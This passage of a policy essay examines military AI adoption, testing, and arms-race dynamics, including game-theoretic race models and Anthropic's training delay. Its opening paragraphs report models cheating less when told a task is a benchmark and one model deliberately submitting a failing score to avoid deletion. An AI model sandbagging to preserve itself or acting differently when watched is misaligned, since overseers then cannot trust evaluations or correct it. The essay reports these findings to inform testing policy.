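Some evidence suggests that this awareness changes what models do. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment by a pseudonymous researcher, in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence had little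 effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The researcher calls the results very tentative, and the chart reporting them covers only one task.

For the military, this matters more for some tests than for others. Detecting signs of a test does not help a model recognise a tank, so a high accuracy score remains fairly good evidence of ability. A low score is weaker evidence of inability, because a model can fail on purpose. IAPS describes one that worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. The most vulnerable tests are those that check whether an AI agent follows orders, reports its mistakes and stays within its permissions, which is what a commander most needs to know before giving an agent any authority.

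A unit could reduce the problem by running a new model alongside its staff on real work and comparing the results without acting on the model's output. The model would then have few clues that anyone was testing it. This would fit the gradual deployment that the Council on Foreign Relations recommends, but it can't show how a model would behave in the opening hours of a major war. Testers would still have to simulate those. Monitoring a model after deployment is another safeguard, but the AI Security Institute finds that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

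## How beliefs about caution affect races between states

Testing takes time, so a military that thinks a rival is about to pull ahead will be tempted to test less. The rival may notice and do the same. The effect of caution on a military therefore depends partly on what each side believes about the other.

### A competition in adoption

Many officials describe the rivalry over military AI as an arms race. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, disagrees in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which states of roughly comparable strength increase their military spending abnormally fast because of pressure from each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4–5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%.

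AI is too small a part of defence budgets to meet this definition. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Scharre told Rodriguez in October 2025 that AI's share was roughly 1%. At that share, doubling AI spending in a single year would add only about one percentage point to the growth of the Pentagon's total spending.

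Military spending may be a poor measure of competition, though, because companies pay most of the cost of frontier AI. Two militaries could compete intensely without either budget changing much. Scharre's own term, "adoption competition", fits better because the outcome depends on which side works out how to use the technology. Plumb and Horowitz likewise expect adoption to decide whether the American or Chinese military comes out ahead.

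Scharre thinks this competition is still dangerous because it creates a security dilemma, in which a state makes its rivals less secure by trying to protect itself. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Gas attacks then harmed soldiers on both sides, and neither side gained much from them.

Scharre worries that each side will hand more decisions to AI to keep up with the other, until commanders can no longer control escalation or end a war. Automated trading has caused similar trouble in stock markets, but regulators now halt trading when prices move too fast, and nobody has the power to halt a war that way.

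Scharre also warns of a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which militaries skip tests to field AI before their rivals. The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, crashed four times during development, killing 30 people. Under pressure to keep to schedule, its managers had run only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 of the 30.

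The Osprey's managers were under pressure from a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. The case therefore shows that hurried militaries cut tests, but not that competition between states causes them to. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy is closer to direct evidence, since it ranked moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. But Hegseth justified the cuts to the testing office mainly as a way to remove redundant work.

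### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this temptation. They imagined teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but the teams could equally be states. The model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*.
- *μ* shows how much capability matters compared with risk-taking.
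- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. The AI works with probability *s*. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*. If it fails, there is a disaster and everyone gets 0.

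The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, but only if this team wins. So

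gain = (*ε*/*μ*) × *s* × *e*, and cost = *ε* × (1/*n*).

The team stops cutting when the two are equal, which gives

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. Every team would be better off if they all chose complete safety, since each would have the same chance of winning without the risk. But when *μ* is less than *e* × *n*, any one of them could then gain by cutting a little.

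The formula shows why more rivals make the race more dangerous. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to cause the disaster itself, but cutting safety still raises its chance of winning by the same amount. Greater enmity raises the value of winning, so teams accept more risk to win.

Which teams cut safety depends on what they know about each other's capability. When teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take more risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety at least Δ below the leader's, which gives it an expected value of at most *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of value a team loses when a rival wins. The leader therefore cuts its safety to Δ/*e*, the level at which overtaking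 stops being worthwhile for the second team. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, an 80% risk of disaster.

The table gives the chance of disaster in four cases, calculated from the formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
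| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but the order of the other two columns varies. When enmity is low, the teams are slightly safer if everything is public than if each knows only its own capability. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

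These percentages can't be used to estimate the real risk from military AI. The model has a single prize, a single finish line, and a disaster that hurts everyone equally, whereas most military accidents mainly harm the force that caused them and nearby civilians. The direction of each effect is more useful than its size, especially for enmity, which never makes the race safer in the model.

The result about information is the least robust. Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, notes that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. A state that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. So whether openness helps depends on what the states learn.

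### When the state that is behind takes a gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) models two states that choose when to deploy a risky technology. In each period, a state can deploy or wait, and waiting gives it some chance of learning more. Deploying the most capable version it can build gives a state the best chance of a decisive advantage, but also the highest chance of a disaster for both states. A less capable version that it understands better is safer. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

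A state that is behind usually waits. It gambles by cutting corners if enmity is high and its less advanced technology still has a decent chance of working. If it catches up, the risk falls, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A state that is hopelessly behind doesn't gamble. The danger is greatest when a state is losing but could still win by gambling. The leader may then take more risk too, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster.

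China might be in that position. Its best AI models trail the American ones by months, and the new American chip rule is meant to widen the gap. In the model, a wider gap could make China give up or make it reckless, depending on how hostile the two countries are and how well older AI models work. Nobody can yet tell which is more likely, and China could also do neither.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most capable version if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Just above that level, the state that is behind holds back. An improvement from 18% to 16% would therefore make each deployment slightly safer but lead to more deployments. Further improvements do reduce the risk, so the finding is an argument for finishing safety work before deploying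 rather than for skipping it.

### What the models leave out

Neither model includes the time between having a technology and being able to use it. In the first, a team wins as soon as it builds its AI. In the second, deployment can fail because a military integrates the technology badly, but this happens by chance, and integration takes no time. So neither model covers the case where one state invents a technology first but its rival fields it first.

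Suppose State A invents a technology eight months before State B does, but needs 30 months to adopt it while State B needs 18. State B then fields the technology in month 26, four months before State A does in month 30. The table varies these hypothetical figures.

| Case | A's lead in invention | A's adoption time | B's adoption time | First to field it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 months | 30 months | 18 months | B, by 4 months |
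| A speeds up invention | 14 | 30 | 18 | A, by 2 |
| A speeds up adoption | 8 | 24 | 18 | A, by 2 |
| A hacking tool | 8 | 3 | 2 | A, by 7 |
| A change to the whole force | 8 | 120 | 108 | B, by 4 |

Saving six months on invention helps State A as much as saving six months on adoption only if State B invents the technology independently. If State B instead copies it eight months after State A invents it, inventing it sooner also lets State B copy it sooner, and State A's lead stays the same. Faster adoption helps in either case. The speed of invention matters most for something like the hacking tool, which both sides can use almost at once. When adoption takes ten years, adopting 10% faster saves 12 months, which is more than the whole lead in invention.

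Tests complicate this. Suppose six of State A's 30 months go on testing. If it skips the tests, it fields the technology in month 24, two months before State B. But suppose the tests would have caught a serious fault that has a 60% chance of being there and takes 12 months to fix in the field. On average, State A then has a working system only after

24 + 0.6 × 12 = 31.2 months,

which is later than if it had tested. Tests save time whenever the chance of such a fault, multiplied by the time needed to repair it, exceeds the length of the tests. That will often be true of a targeting system and seldom of a chatbot for memos. If the tests can run while troops are training, skipping them may save no time at all.

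A state that cares only about being first might still skip the tests, since it has a 40% chance of beating State B. This is the same gamble as in Stafford and colleagues' model, and it explains why a desperate state may cut tests that would have made it faster on average.

### How each side's haste justifies the other's

A government that sees caution as a liability will treat a rival's haste as a reason to hurry, and the rival can reason the same way. Pentagon officials have made this argument for years. In May 2023, as some technologists called for a six-month pause in AI development, the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, warned that a pause could give adversaries an advantage, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023). In September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's top AI official, responded to new calls for a slowdown by saying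 that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as Graham reports.

Stanley's argument is strong if small leads are decisive and China would not slow down in return. No public evidence shows that China would slow down. But "disarmament" is a misleading word for most proposed forms of caution, because a military gives up no weapons by testing a new model for longer. The word fits better for slowing the training of new models, which is a bigger step, although it still treats AI as a weapon.

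People who want a slowdown also worry about acting alone. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down together. They and Stanley agree that this pressure exists but disagree about whether governments should try to remove it.

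### When restraint pays without a treaty

If caution is an asset, State A should test its systems even if State B tests nothing, because testing gets it a working system sooner on average. It can make this choice without a treaty or trust in anyone. It might even welcome State B's haste, believing that State B will end up with weapons that fail. Scharre similarly argues that reliable systems are a strength in the long run, even if rigorous testing is a burden at first.

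Rival states can each rush to adopt frontier AI because the other is rushing. Only one of them has to believe that haste is a mistake to stop this cycle, because that state then has no reason to copy its rival's haste.

But a self-interested state guards only against harm it expects to suffer itself. Suppose an AI system that analyses intelligence wrongly concludes that an attack is coming, and a government strikes first, starting a war that hurts both countries. A state that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing such an error, so an agreement could achieve something that self-interest can't. On Stafford and colleagues' account, a bad enough rivalry can also make even a self-interested state gamble.

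### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic has tried some restraint on its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In November the company delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

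Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It comes from a highly uncertain model of AI progress, but if it is even roughly right, Anthropic gave up very little.

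Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout.

The six-week delay will barely affect the US military, because the Pentagon has moved most of its classified work to other companies' models and adoption takes months or years anyway. It is too early to know whether any competitor will follow. The delay shows that a company can slow one part of its work without losing much ground, but it doesn't show that a country can.

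Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the most advanced AI safe would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is far shorter than that, so Lifland wants the United States to pause soon, as a signal to China, and then try hard to negotiate.

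### If small leads matter less

Both assume that a few months could matter a great deal, because they are thinking of AI that speeds up its own development. For military adoption, electricity's slow spread suggests that a few months matter little. If a force needs decades to get most of the benefit, a rival that starts eight months later has plenty of time to respond, and a few more months of testing do little harm.

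Cyber operations are the main exception, because they require so little organisational change that a state can turn a lead in invention into a military lead within weeks. This makes the case for haste stronger there than for almost any other use. But an AI tool that escapes its owner's control can also spread quickly, and criminals have already stolen and used American cyberweapons. The argument for speed in cyberwarfare also doesn't apply to weapons that take ten years to integrate.

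### Announcements and fielded weapons

Rivals can't assess each other's software by counting it, as they can with ships and aircraft. Scharre told Rodriguez that a state can hardly know whether its swarming algorithm is better than an opponent's without fighting. Governments therefore have to judge rivals' capabilities from speeches, budgets, contracts and demonstrations, most of which come long before a force can use the technology.

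In the worked example, State A announces its invention in month 0 and can use it in month 30. If State B reacts to the announcement, it has 30 months to rush its own programme, and State A may then rush in response. Both could do this before either has fielded anything. If State B waited to see what State A could do, it would avoid a false alarm but might respond too late, and possibly much too late if the invention were a hacking tool that can be adopted quickly.

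A weapons programme justified by a race can continue after the race is over, as the atomic bomb programme did. The United States built the bomb partly because it feared that Germany was building one. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were wrong, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. The programme went ahead with that test even though Germany had been out of the war for two months.

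There is much less evidence on how governments react to AI announcements. American officials often cite China as a reason to move quickly, but they would probably want faster procurement anyway. Analysts who treat the Chinese military's requests for bids as fielded weapons will overestimate its capabilities. Chinese analysts could make the same mistake with the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy. Scharre advises officials to stop talking about an arms race because the phrase may encourage others to take shortcuts.

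### Could a feared breakthrough prompt an attack?

Stafford and colleagues compare the incentives in their model to those behind preventive attacks, because a state that fears what its rival will do next has a reason to act first. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, before Iraq had a bomb. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it.

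Before attacking a rival to stop its AI development, a government would have to believe that a breakthrough was close, that it would be decisive, and that an attack could prevent it. Slow adoption gives the government less reason to believe the breakthrough would be decisive, because it could use the delay to copy the technology, find a counter or look for allies. It is also doubtful that an attack could prevent the breakthrough. Bombs can destroy data centres, but a copy of the model and the people who know how to build another may survive elsewhere.

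More worryingly, slow adoption also lengthens the period in which a frightened rival might decide to strike. Between month 0 and month 30, State A has shown that it may become much stronger but has not yet done so. Leaders who boast about a breakthrough years before their forces can use it risk such a strike for very little in return.

A nuclear crisis would be more dangerous still. If a state believed that its opponent's AI could find and destroy its nuclear weapons, it might launch them before it lost them, even if the AI didn't actually work. No state is publicly known to have attacked another over AI, so all of this is reasoning from theory and from older weapons.

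### Confidence-building measures

Governments can try to lower these fears with confidence-building measures, which make their intentions easier to judge. Scharre suggests codes of conduct, joint declarations, meetings between experts, and more openness about how militaries test AI. Armstrong and colleagues' model is a reason to choose carefully what to reveal. A state may cut its precautions if it learns that a rival is close behind, but it has less reason to do so if it learns that the rival tests its systems thoroughly.

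Public statements are weak evidence of caution, because a government can publish principles and skip the tests without satellites detecting it. Scharre therefore puts more weight on costly signals, such as spending on safety research and test facilities, which a state would be less likely to fund if it intended to cut corners.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a more ambitious bargain, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the state that is behind promises not to pursue one kind of technology. Under some conditions, both states would keep the bargain without anyone to enforce it. It is hard to imagine the United States offering China such terms for military AI while it is tightening its chip controls.

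Progress so far is modest. Horowitz and Kahn warned in February 2026 that international cooperation on military AI was lagging. In September the White House took steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei praises in a footnote. A hotline could help the two governments explain an accident before either retaliates, but neither would learn from it how well the other tests its systems.

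Other governments can also see how the Pentagon treats its own safeguards. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. An analyst in Beijing could reasonably take the vacancies and the cuts to operational testing as signs that the United States is in a hurry to adopt AI. Filling the other seven posts would cost very little and would not require an agreement with China.
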